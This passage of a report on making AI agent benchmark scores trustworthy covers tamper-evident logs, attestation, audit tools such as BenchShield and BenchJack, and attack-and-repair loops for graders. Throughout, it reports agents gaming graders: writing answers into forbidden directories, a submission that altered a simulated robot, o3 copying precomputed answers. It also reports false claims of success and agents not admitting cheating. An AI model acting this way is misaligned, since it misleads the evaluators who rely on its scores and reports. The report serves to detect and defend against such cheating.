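A *digital signature* adds further protection because only the holder of a private key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker without the private key could rewrite the chain but could not sign the resulting hash, 52c6.

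*Append-only storage* allows records to be added but not changed or deleted. A chain reveals that a record has changed but cannot restore the original, so operators benefit from using both.

These methods are already in ordinary use in CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording activity in cloud accounts, which can produce a signed digest every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the hashes of the last hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. AWS says the validation tool works backwards through the digests and reports any period it cannot verify because a digest is missing or invalid. This protects records of activity in the operator's cloud account, but the operator still has to record the agent's commands separately.

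### What a chain misses

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 agent actions at ten positions. The chain alone revealed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last record, because no later record contained its hash. It also missed all ten *forks*, in which an attacker presents a second, internally consistent history, like the rewritten log that ends in 52c6.

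| Problem | Does a chain reveal it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| A record changed or removed in the middle | Yes | An outside copy, to recover the original |
| Missing records at the end | No | Frequent outside copies of the latest hash, and a closing entry for each run |
| A history rewritten from some point onwards | No | An earlier hash that someone else holds |
| A stolen signing key | No | Keeping the key on another machine, or replacing it after every record |
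| A false entry at the source | No | An independent record of the same event |
| An event that never reached the log | No | Sending every action through the recorder, and comparing its log with other records |

Bindschaedler and colleagues closed the gap at the end of the log by using a *Merkle tree* to combine the hashes of each batch of 100 records into one. A reviewer can then check a single record with about seven other hashes, without seeing the rest of the batch, so an operator can disclose one run and keep other tasks private. When the researchers also published the combined hashes, they detected every fork. The logs were synthetic and the tampering was simple, so the perfect scores confirm that the method works as designed but do not show how well it would resist a skilled attacker.

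The overhead was small, at about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record. Publishing the hashes on a public blockchain would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 records, but few evaluators need one. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain with append-only storage is enough for internal audits. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on who should hold the hashes. Most evaluators could send the hashes to an outside auditor instead.

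#### Stolen keys and lost records

Anyone who steals the signing key can sign a false history. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that protects records written before an attacker takes over the machine. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in a faster logging system.

The logging machine and the auditor start with the same secret key. After each record, the machine uses its key to update a short code that authenticates the log so far. It then derives a new key and erases the old one. Nobody can work backwards from the new key to the old one, but the auditor can recreate all the keys from the first. An attacker who steals the current key can therefore forge new records but cannot alter old ones without detection.

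The design must also stop an attacker from deleting recent records and restoring an older code that matches the remaining records. Zhao and colleagues encrypt the stored codes for this reason.

None of these measures ensures that a record is true. Kelsey cautioned in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

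Records can also disappear without tampering. Under heavy load, Zhao and colleagues' system lost almost no records, while the other systems they tested lost 31–98% of theirs. An operator who plans to run thousands of agents at once should test the recorder at that load, because a reviewer may be unable to tell whether missing records were lost to overload or deleted by an agent.

### A score that others can recompute

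A chain protects a wrong score just as well as a right one. Operators should therefore also keep enough evidence for someone else to work out the verdict again. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Before the run, record the hashes of the task files, grader, container images and agent program, along with the model's name and settings and the rules for retries and errors. If the tests use a secret seed, choose one too long to guess and record only its hash.
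2. During the run, store the submission, the grader's inputs and outputs, and the records made outside the sandbox.
3. Afterwards, combine these files into a bundle, sign its hash and give a copy of the hash to someone outside the team.
4. Recompute the verdict from the bundle and compare it with the reported score.

Fixing the grader in advance also prevents the operator from choosing a more favourable one after seeing the results.

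Parts of this procedure already exist. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI research agents in which evaluators register the model, the information it may use and its budget. Anyone with the frozen evidence can replay the decision offline. *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of security scanners for AI models, published its test files' hashes, its software versions and all 510 execution records, from which it computed its results directly. SplitBench's stored evidence also lets an operator recompute a verdict. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes sealing the record of an entire agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle tree log.

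Model developers rarely provide anything comparable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers currently ask the public "to trust benchmark results without evidence" when they release models.

If a model runs on a provider's servers, it is hard to fix the model version in advance, because the evaluator can record the model's name but cannot inspect what runs under that name. Some providers return a "system fingerprint" with each response, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that different model names sometimes share a fingerprint. An evaluator may therefore be able to recompute an old verdict but not repeat the run that produced it.

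### Hardware attestation

An outsider who receives a signed bundle must still trust that the operator ran the stated model and grader. *Hardware attestation* aims to reduce this reliance by using a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. The processor computes a hash of the code loaded there and signs a report containing the hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signing key traces back to the processor's manufacturer. An outsider can compare the reported hash with that of the published code.

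*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) runs AI benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer sends the TEE an encrypted model, and the auditor sends it encrypted test code and data, so the developer doesn't have to reveal the model to the auditor, or the auditor the test to the developer. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, code and data to the result.

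The prototype ran a small version of Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in the available memory, on three benchmarks of knowledge, summarisation and toxic content. Processing 100,000 tokens in the TEE cost $5.80, about 48 times the usual $0.12 on a GPU. The same work cost $2.61 on ordinary processors without the TEE. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens a second, so an agent run of a million tokens would take more than six days. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support attestation to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they did not build that version or test agents.

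TEEs are widely used. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use them to protect biometric data and that cloud providers sell them to protect workloads. Using them to prove evaluation results is still mostly a proposal. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both rent out TEEs, but neither offers attested model responses through its main AI service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists proving that a particular safety evaluation produced a particular result as a possible use, but concludes that AI chips need more research and development before regulators could rely on them for this. *Referential Security* says the infrastructure for managing the keys at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI.

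Attestation also requires the outsider to trust new parties, including the hardware manufacturer. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a report on how a machine started does not identify the model version unless the hardware has also measured the model's files. Attestation proves only that the stated grader ran, so an attested grader with weak tests would still accept bad work.

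A cheaper first step might be to run only the grader in a TEE. Ordinary grading code needs no GPU, so this would avoid most of the cost Schnabl and colleagues measured. Outsiders could then confirm which code produced the verdict, but they would still rely on the operator's records of what the agent did.

### BenchShield's records and verdicts

BenchShield, built on the open-source evaluation framework BenchFlow, collects evidence from the software that runs an evaluation and checks that evidence against a fixed model of how a run should proceed. Zheng and colleagues divide a run into six stages: setup, the agent's work, the handoff to the grader, grading, collection of the score, and release of the results.

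During these stages, BenchShield records six kinds of event that can affect the score:

- a resource becomes visible to someone
- someone changes or takes control of a resource
- a declared file passes to the grader
- the grader runs on particular inputs
- the harness reads a score from a particular source
- logs, feedback or other material goes to someone

A seventh kind attaches an auditor model's judgement to stored evidence.

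Before a run, BenchShield examines the task files for possible ways to cheat. In tests on three benchmarks, it recovered 77–100% of the complete exploit routes that people had already identified, compared with 23–94% for BenchJack. After the run, it gives one of four verdicts:

- **Checked:** the run satisfied all the checks that applied to it.
- **VectorExposed:** the task offers a way to cheat, but there is no evidence that the agent used it.
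- **AgentViolation:** the evidence shows that the agent tried or used a forbidden route, even if it gained nothing.
- **Inconclusive:** evidence is missing or contradictory, or BenchShield does not support this kind of run.

Distinguishing an exposed task from a violation lets an operator repair a faulty task without accusing agents that passed it honestly.

#### The accuracy figures

Zheng and colleagues tested the verdicts on 144 runs. They ran known solutions on safe versions of tasks, guided agents through honest solutions on vulnerable ones, and replayed known exploits.

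| Kind of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, safe task | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, vulnerable task | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Known exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121, which gives the reported accuracy of 96%. Counting inconclusive results as failures lowers the figure to 84%. No exploit received the Checked verdict, but three honest runs received AgentViolation, so a person should review the evidence before acting on that verdict. The runs were staged, so accuracy could differ for agents working freely.

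A model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones as cheating. The 36% is not directly comparable with the 96%, because the model classified a separate sample of 40 runs and had to give a yes-or-no answer. A lack of evidence would normally lower accuracy only to about 50%, the level of guessing, so the model may have applied a different standard of cheating from the human annotators. The result supports collecting evidence from outside the transcript, but the gap between the two figures probably overstates how much that evidence adds.

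The checks on recorded events need no model and take less than two minutes, so an operator could apply them to every run. Adding the auditor models raises the cost to $5–10 per run.

#### Why 69% is not a general cheating rate

Zheng and colleagues drew on more than 31,000 public runs to build a collection of 456, each reviewed by three people. They found reward hacking in 314 (69%), counting failed attempts. That is not a general rate, because the collection was designed for studying how agents cheat and includes exploits that researchers had deliberately prompted. Most of its runs also came from maintainers' checks of Terminal-Bench 3. The 314 runs are about 1% of the 31,000, but that is not a general rate either, because nobody reviewed the other runs in the same way.

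The collection is more useful for showing when cheating happens. The typical first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the typical first success at 76%, usually after the agent had done legitimate work. A recorder that captured only the start and end of a run would miss most of the cheating.

#### Two cases that needed different evidence

In one run, an agent used the sandbox provider's management service to place its answer in a directory it was not allowed to change. The grader rejected the answer and the agent scored zero. Only the record of the run showed the attempt, and a review of the task's files could not have revealed this method because none of them mentioned the service.

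In a robotics task, the log of the agent's actions looked harmless because the agent had written only the program it was supposed to submit. When the grader ran it, the program altered the simulated robot so that almost any movement would pass. The evidence against the agent was the program and its edit history, so operators should store the submission and its earlier versions along with the log.

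BenchShield still depends partly on the agent's environment. Commands run inside the container, where BenchShield's recorder cannot capture them, so it reconstructs them from the stream of tool calls. A falsified tool call like those in the ExploitGym transcripts could plausibly make this reconstruction inaccurate. Independent records from the host and proxy would make the falsification harder to hide. Benchmarks must also be converted to BenchFlow's format before BenchShield can check them.

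### Checking a score after the run

Operators with no such instruments can still test a recorded score. In October 2026, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, proposed four checks:

- Does the benchmark's grader give the same result when it runs again on the saved output?
- Can a reviewer trace the answer to computation or to permitted inputs?
- Does the agent's final claim of success match the evidence?
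- Do five runs of the same task give the same kind of result?

The first three checks use files that many benchmarks already save. Models help label the evidence, but fixed rules produce every verdict, and the original score stays the same.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, 19 of 84 recorded passes satisfied all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did. Even an honest pass fails the checks if the agent cannot repeat it reliably. This was the main problem on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes came from tasks the agent sometimes failed.

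Re-running the grader is the most direct test for a false record. On Agents' Last Exam, between two and nine recorded passes per model failed when the researchers graded the saved output again. A mismatch can have causes other than tampering, but each one is worth explaining. When the grader could run offline, five repeats on the same output always gave the same verdict, but the researchers could not grade 11 of the 108 tasks this way.

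The agent's own report is much less dependable. On the 97 tasks that the researchers could regrade, Claude Opus 5 made 17 confirmed false claims of success and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 55. The check does not show whether the agent knew a claim was false.

Tracing answers has a serious gap. When Sediqin and colleagues inserted correct answers with no supporting work into clean runs, the check flagged 36 of 38. When a program had written the answer instead, the check flagged only 2 of 45, because the value looked like the result of a computation. The check also relies on the transcript, so a falsified transcript could make an invented answer look genuine.

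BenchShield provides better evidence about who changed what, because it records events as the harness executes them. The Trust Layer is easier to add to an existing benchmark and also reveals unreliable passes, which BenchShield does not check for. An operator could run BenchShield's model-free checks and regrade the saved output for every pass, but do the five repeated runs only for results that will influence an important decision.

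## Testing the harness before it is used

Operators can find many faults in a harness before any published score depends on it. The simplest tests use submissions whose correct verdict is already known. In the most demanding test, operators have a capable agent try to pass the tasks without doing the work.

### Six checks in order

A grader that rejects everything would do well on most security tests, so the operator first has to confirm that it accepts a correct solution.

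| Order | Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution passes | The solution, the environment or the grader is broken, so a score of zero says nothing about the agent |
| 2 | An agent that does nothing fails | The grader gives credit without evidence of work |
| 3 | Plausible wrong solutions fail | The tests are too weak to tell finished work from unfinished work |
| 4 | Someone without the reference solution can solve the task | The instruction or environment lacks something, the grader accepts only the author's method, or the task may simply be very hard |
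| 5 | Known kinds of tampering fail | A standard protection is missing or misconfigured |
| 6 | An authorised attacker cannot pass without doing the work | The harness has a weakness that the earlier checks missed |

After any change to the grader, the operator should start again from the first check, because repairs often break things that used to work.

#### Reference solutions

The reference solution has to pass on the operator's own machines as well as the benchmark author's. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official graders of several benchmarks before using them to assess a system that writes graders automatically. Of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed on 22, another 10 produced no verdict, and one task's environment did not build. They attributed these failures to their own environment and excluded the tasks. An operator who skipped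 this check could have mistaken agents' failures on those 33 tasks for a lack of ability.

A single pass is weak evidence if the grader is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues ran each submission three times on 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and on two tasks the same submission received different verdicts.

#### Empty submissions

The benchmark τ²-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks in which they talk to customers and update a database. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of the 146 airline and banking tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined. The grader checked only the database, which a correct agent would leave unchanged in those tasks. Such tasks need another test, for example of what the agent tells the customer.

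Other benchmarks pass this check. *Anchor* (2026) reports that on all 300 tasks of ERP-Bench, a benchmark of work in business software, the reference solution earned full marks and doing nothing earned zero.

#### Plausible wrong solutions

Zhang and colleagues made *near-misses* by removing one step from a reference solution or slightly changing one value. On a further 33 τ²-bench tasks, the grader rejected the empty submission but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught 53% of the near-misses on those tasks, so an agent that skipped a required step had roughly an even chance of passing. The researchers also tested correct solutions that differed harmlessly from the reference, and the grader rejected none of these on τ²-bench.

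Software can easily produce wrong solutions, but a person has to examine the ones that pass. The official tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted 44 of 133 damaged versions of the reference result. Some of the damage may not have mattered to the task, so the 44 acceptances are not necessarily all faults in the tests.

A grader can pass these checks and still be insecure. On 138 of the 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the grader consistently accepted the reference patch and rejected both an empty patch and one with a line missing. Yet Wang and colleagues could pass almost every task in the benchmark with one exploit. The checks missed it because it interferes with the test report, and none of the patches they use does that.

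#### Solvable tasks

A reference solution shows that a task's author, who already knows the answer, can solve it. The operator also needs to know whether an agent can solve it from the instruction alone. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, typically used three pilot runs to test each candidate task. Reviewers read the logs to tell whether failures came from the agent's lack of ability or from problems such as ambiguous instructions or missing software.

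A task that no agent passes may be hard or broken. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 tasks submitted for Terminal-Bench 3 that no agent had passed honestly:

- 78 had a working reference solution and no visible fault.
- 21 lacked enough evidence that a solution existed.
- 14 had a reference solution that failed.
- 8 had failed mostly because of infrastructure. On one of them, all 18 attempts ended before the agent could do any substantial work.
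- 4 were passable only by cheating.

Even the group of 78 tasks is uncertain, since 53 of them had only one recorded run of the reference solution. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend publishing this kind of evidence along with the pass rate.

Some benchmarks, such as ExploitGym, include tasks that may have no solution. An operator who wants to keep such tasks could score them separately and give agents a way to report that a task seems impossible.

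#### Known tampering

The operator can turn reported attacks into a permanent set of tests, with at least one test for each of the eight flaw classes that could apply to the harness. If an old attack still works, the harness lacks a known fix, and the operator can apply that fix before commissioning a costly audit.

Results that are too good can also reveal tampering. In ERP-Bench, an agent can type a false price into a purchase order, so the grader calculates the cost from the suppliers' actual offers. *Anchor* then looked for runs that earned full marks and beat the reference plan, which would have suggested a flaw in the grader, and found none. Any benchmark with a known best result can use this test.

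The same checks work for a model judge. For its 40 judged tasks, the hypothetical company could submit a good document, an empty one, a document that omits one requirement, and a poor one that contains instructions to the judge.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in 2025, predates automated audits of this kind. It has two main requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being measured, and *outcome validity* means that the grader reports success only when the agent has completed the task. According to Wang and colleagues, the checklist paper found by manual inspection that some benchmarks overestimated performance by up to 100%.

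Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, their benchmark of attacks on web applications. The checklist recommends pilot experiments, and in one of them an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been too hard for it. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but had contacted the server directly. In version 2.0, the server accepts traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

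The checklist also revealed a weak test of database attacks. The old grader checked whether a certain command appeared in the database's logs, but not whether the database had executed it. Agents must now extract data from a specified column. The change affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers benchmark validity in general, including honest mistakes in tasks and tests, but a person has to apply it. Wang and colleagues wrote a narrower list about agents that manipulate their own evaluation, and built BenchJack to apply the same ideas automatically.

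### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the agent finds the grading code, the task files and the official way to start an evaluation. It maps every point where the evaluated agent's output reaches the grader.
2. Flaw scan: the agent looks for each of the eight flaw classes, with help from ordinary code-analysis tools. It records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
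3. Exploit construction: the agent builds an exploit, runs it and improves it to pass as many tasks as possible without solving them.

The exploit has to work during a normal evaluation. It must use the official starting point and a standard agent program, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a run. It cannot change the benchmark beforehand. Anyone who controls the harness can produce a false score, so an exploit that broke these rules would not show that an agent could produce one during a run.

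Wang and colleagues' Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions for people who design or review a benchmark. The examples below are paraphrased.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Does the harness confirm that its grading scripts are unchanged before running them? |
| Input handling | 4 | Does it check the format of everything the agent submits? |
| Model judges | 5 | Does the judge assess specific claims or actions instead of the whole transcript? |
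| Scoring | 5 | Do crashed attempts still count in the total? |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Does the grader actually call the validation functions it contains? |
| Sandbox permissions | 5 | Has someone reviewed the permissions of each task separately? |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Has someone attacked the whole process, from setup to scoring? |

The hypothetical company would fail the scoring question, since its harness drops attempts that end in a grading error.

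#### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten popular benchmarks of agent work, including coding, web browsing and desktop use. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws and built a working exploit for every benchmark. The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

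The working exploits are stronger evidence than the number of flaws. An AI agent identified the flaws by reading code, and some of them only make other attacks easier. The near-perfect scores don't indicate how often agents cheat in practice, because BenchJack could study the grading code at length and was instructed to exploit it.

Some benchmarks tried to protect their answers but failed. MLE-bench used file permissions to keep the agent out of its private test data, and a check of those permissions alone would have found nothing wrong. But MLE-bench had created that data by splitting public data with a fixed random seed, so anyone with the public data could recreate the answers. The exploit got a perfect score on 74 of 75 competitions.

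#### Repair or redesign

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, the share of tasks it could pass had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena (tasks on imitation websites) and OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer). SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

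Those four benchmarks went through up to three rounds of attack and repair. By the end, BenchJack could not pass any task in WebArena or OSWorld by cheating, and its success rate on the other two was below 10%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. The benchmarks that improved had strong isolation, predictable scoring and strict rules for reading the agent's output. Their remaining faults were mostly mistakes in code that the agent could not change, so each repair stayed in place. When the agent's code runs in the same process as the grader, it can interfere with the repaired code, so the designer has to move the grader out of that process.

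The explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose the four benchmarks because they had done well in the first round. SWE-bench Pro was among them even though its main flaws included poor isolation, so the design alone did not predict the outcome perfectly. Operators can get a more direct answer by attacking the harness again after the first repair. If new exploits work on nearly as many tasks as before, further patches are probably a waste of effort.

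### Automatic repair and honest solutions

BenchJack's repair loop has an attacker and a repairer. A repairer can stop every attack by making the grader reject nearly everything, so the loop also needs a test of honest work. Zhong and colleagues included one in their June 2026 study, which used three agents:

1. A *hacker* tries up to three times to pass the task without solving it.
2. A *fixer* changes the grader to block the exploit.
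3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes.

The hacker could read the grader's code. Fixers shared repairs across tasks that used the same evaluation software. A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, ran the loop for up to ten rounds. The researchers then tested the result with stronger attacking models, which could not see the code, though some received hints about publicly reported exploits.

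| Benchmark | Submissions | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics processors) | Gemini 3.1 Pro attacks, with hints | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro attacks, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7 attacks, no hints | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro honest solutions | 98% | 0%, or 98% after a further correction |
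| Terminal-Bench (77 tasks) | Gemini 3.1 Pro attacks, with hints | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro attacks, no hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench grader blocked every attack in the test, but at first it also blocked every honest solution. To save compute, the researchers had used the reference solution as the solver, which never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom code. The loop therefore did not detect that a repair had disabled that function. One round happened to fix the problem, but later rounds brought it back by importing repairs from other tasks. The researchers then had the fixer relax the excessive restrictions, which restored the pass rate for honest solutions without letting any of the test attacks through.

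The zeros also come from a fixed set of attacks. Zhong and colleagues collected the KernelBench attacks once and ran the same submissions through each version of the grader. The repairs stopped those attacks, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to the repairs.

On Terminal-Bench, a solver model tested each repair, but honest passes still fell by 11 percentage points. In one task, on debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking success but also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different formula.

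#### Stronger attackers and better checks

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues published a stricter version of the loop. It first moves the grader into a separate sandbox and gives it only listed files from the agent's work. A weaker model then attacks and repairs each task for up to 15 rounds. A repair passes only if a reviewing model approves it, the repaired task still accepts a collection of earlier honest solutions, and a new agent can solve the task without seeing the grader or the reference solution.

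The new agent finds problems that tests with stored solutions miss. On one image-classification task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but a new honest solution failed because it needed a file that the repair had removed from the list. The fixer restored the file and kept the added protection.

GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked them. Each model tried with no extra information, with descriptions of eight known exploits, and with the grader's code. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening.

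| Model | No extra information | Known exploits | Grader's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

The defenses built by a weaker model clearly hindered stronger models, and honest work suffered much less than in the June study. But when Opus 5 could read the grader, it still cheated successfully on 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three tries. Most of these tasks would therefore be unsafe if their grading code became known.

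The same gap appeared on KernelBench. After hardening, Opus 5 never succeeded on the benchmark's 53 tasks without the code, but it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it.

#### Which parts of the loop mattered

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and had Opus 5 test each version on Terminal-Bench.

| Version | Attacks using known exploits | Attacks using the grader's code | Honest attempts |
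|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| No separate grader | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| In-loop attacker cannot read the grader | 15.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Fixed list of files passed to the grader | 14.1% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| No checks on repairs | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Without the separate grader, the success rate of known exploits rose from 5.2% to 82.0%. Separation is particularly effective against these eight exploits because they all tamper with the environment where the tests run. Fifteen rounds of repair did little to stop these attacks while the agent and grader shared an environment, which fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion about redesign.

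The version with no checks on repairs had the lowest attack rates, but its honest pass rate also fell by 20 percentage points. Anyone who reports that a repaired grader resists attacks should therefore also report its honest pass rate.

Extra rounds brought smaller gains. An attacker with the code succeeded 96.1% of the time after separation, 76.8% after two rounds, and 63.1% after fifteen. Collecting attacks in advance and making one repair used fewer resources, but left a success rate of 83.3% if the repair had to pass the usual checks.

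### What an audit can miss

An audit can find only the weaknesses its attacker can find. In Zeng and colleagues' loop, a task counts as robust when a new round of attacks fails, but they describe this as a result of the search, not a guarantee. In one KernelBench task, the loop stopped after five repairs, and Opus 5 then found another way to inflate the measured speed. The timer counted only work done on the graphics processor, so the program could avoid being timed by doing the work elsewhere.

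People may notice weaknesses a model overlooks. In the June study's Terminal-Bench test, the exploits people had found remained much more effective after hardening than the attacks Gemini devised. An audit for an important evaluation should include human testers, or at least published exploits that people have found.

Different ways of counting can also change the result. Zhong and colleagues reported that models without the grader's code could cheat on 16% of tasks from five benchmarks (323 of 1,968). The October paper reports 22% (409 of 1,860), with the same total of 3,632 successful cheating runs. The entire difference comes from the Terminal-Bench family, so neither percentage is a precise estimate.

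Model safeguards can stop an audit before it tests anything, as in most of the attacks on the original graders in the SplitBench study. An operator should record these attempts as untested, because counting them as failed attacks would make the grader look safer than it is. The operator could then use another model, ask people to complete the test, or arrange access to a model with fewer safeguards.

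An agent told to break a harness needs the same containment as an agent in a cyber evaluation. Its written authorisation should name the systems it may attack and the people who can stop it. The agent should work on a copy of the harness with no live credentials or outside connections. Any part the authorisation excludes, such as the container software, needs a separate test.

Some faults cannot be fixed by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need different evaluation infrastructure, and an operator without it should drop them.

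Operators should repeat the audit when they plan to test a more capable model, when they change the harness, and when somebody publishes a new kind of exploit. They can run the known solutions and old attacks automatically after every change and save the adversarial search for these occasions. Zeng and colleagues' full loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in recorded model fees, so the hypothetical company might pay around $230 for its 160 tested tasks. These figures exclude some model calls and all staff time, and people would still need to review the repairs.

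## Reviewing runs and deciding which scores count

A harness that passes every test before use can still record false passes, because a new agent may find a weakness that earlier attackers missed. Evaluators therefore also review the runs, and they need a rule for handling the scores of *tainted* runs, in which the agent cheated.

### Rules, models and people

The cheapest way to review runs is with a fixed rule, such as a program that flags every run in which the agent opened a protected file. Rules are consistent, and an agent can't change their results by argument, but they catch only what the people who wrote them anticipated. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, describes a search for runs in which the model refused the task. Keywords such as "sorry" found a few refusals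 but missed those that other models worded differently.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) classified runs using only rules, and 100 of them were then checked by hand. The classification was correct for 47 of the 50 flagged runs, and none of the 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. That is a good result, but a sample of 50 with no exploits is still compatible with missed exploits in up to about 6% of unflagged runs.

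A model reviewer can recognise cheating that nobody wrote a rule for. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared two model reviewers with human graders. One question was whether the agent had access to information that gave away the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that people confirmed and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%.

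These error rates matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating. At GPT-5.4's rates, the reviewer would catch 35 of them, miss 15 and flag 152 clean runs, so about four in five flags would be false. Using both models doesn't remove the trade-off. Counting a run as cheating if either model flagged it caught 75% of cases but wrongly flagged 20% of clean runs, while a stricter combination wrongly flagged 4% and caught only 39%.

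Model reviewers also make predictable mistakes. They overlook events in the middle of long transcripts, report things that are not there, and sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting long transcripts and making the reviewer cite the passage behind each finding. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that gives several models the intended solution, the original score and examples of what to report. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. Supplying the intended solution made false positives much less common on hacking challenges, where a flag can be hidden in many legitimate places.

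People have to settle the doubtful cases, but they can't read everything. Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluations use 100 million to a billion tokens per task. Some of the problems the models found would also have been difficult or impossible for the human graders to find unaided. Those graders saw the models' findings before grading the final test set, which may have influenced them. Dubois and colleagues recommend that graders work without seeing the reviewer's output.

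Reading a random sample can at least rule out widespread problems. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if a person reads about 75 transcripts and finds no violations, the true rate is probably below 5%, assuming the person would notice 80% of violations. For the hypothetical company with 1,000 runs per agent, nearly 50 of each agent's runs could still be tainted.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is no substitute for reviewing its run. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In Thaman's tests, models with visible reasoning stated no rationale for 28% of their exploits.

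### Why a reviewer should not set the verdict

A model reviewer reads text that the agent wrote, so the agent may be able to influence it. The reviewer also makes mistakes without any such influence, at the rates above. It is safer to let the grader decide whether the work passes and use the reviewer only to flag runs. A person then checks each flag against records the agent could not change, and the harness stores the grader's verdict and the review label separately. An agent that fools the reviewer can keep a pass the grader gave it by mistake, but it can't turn a failure into a pass.

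Thaman's benchmark scores each run separately for correctness and integrity. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers that the task had not mentioned and copied them. The run counted as both correct and an exploit.

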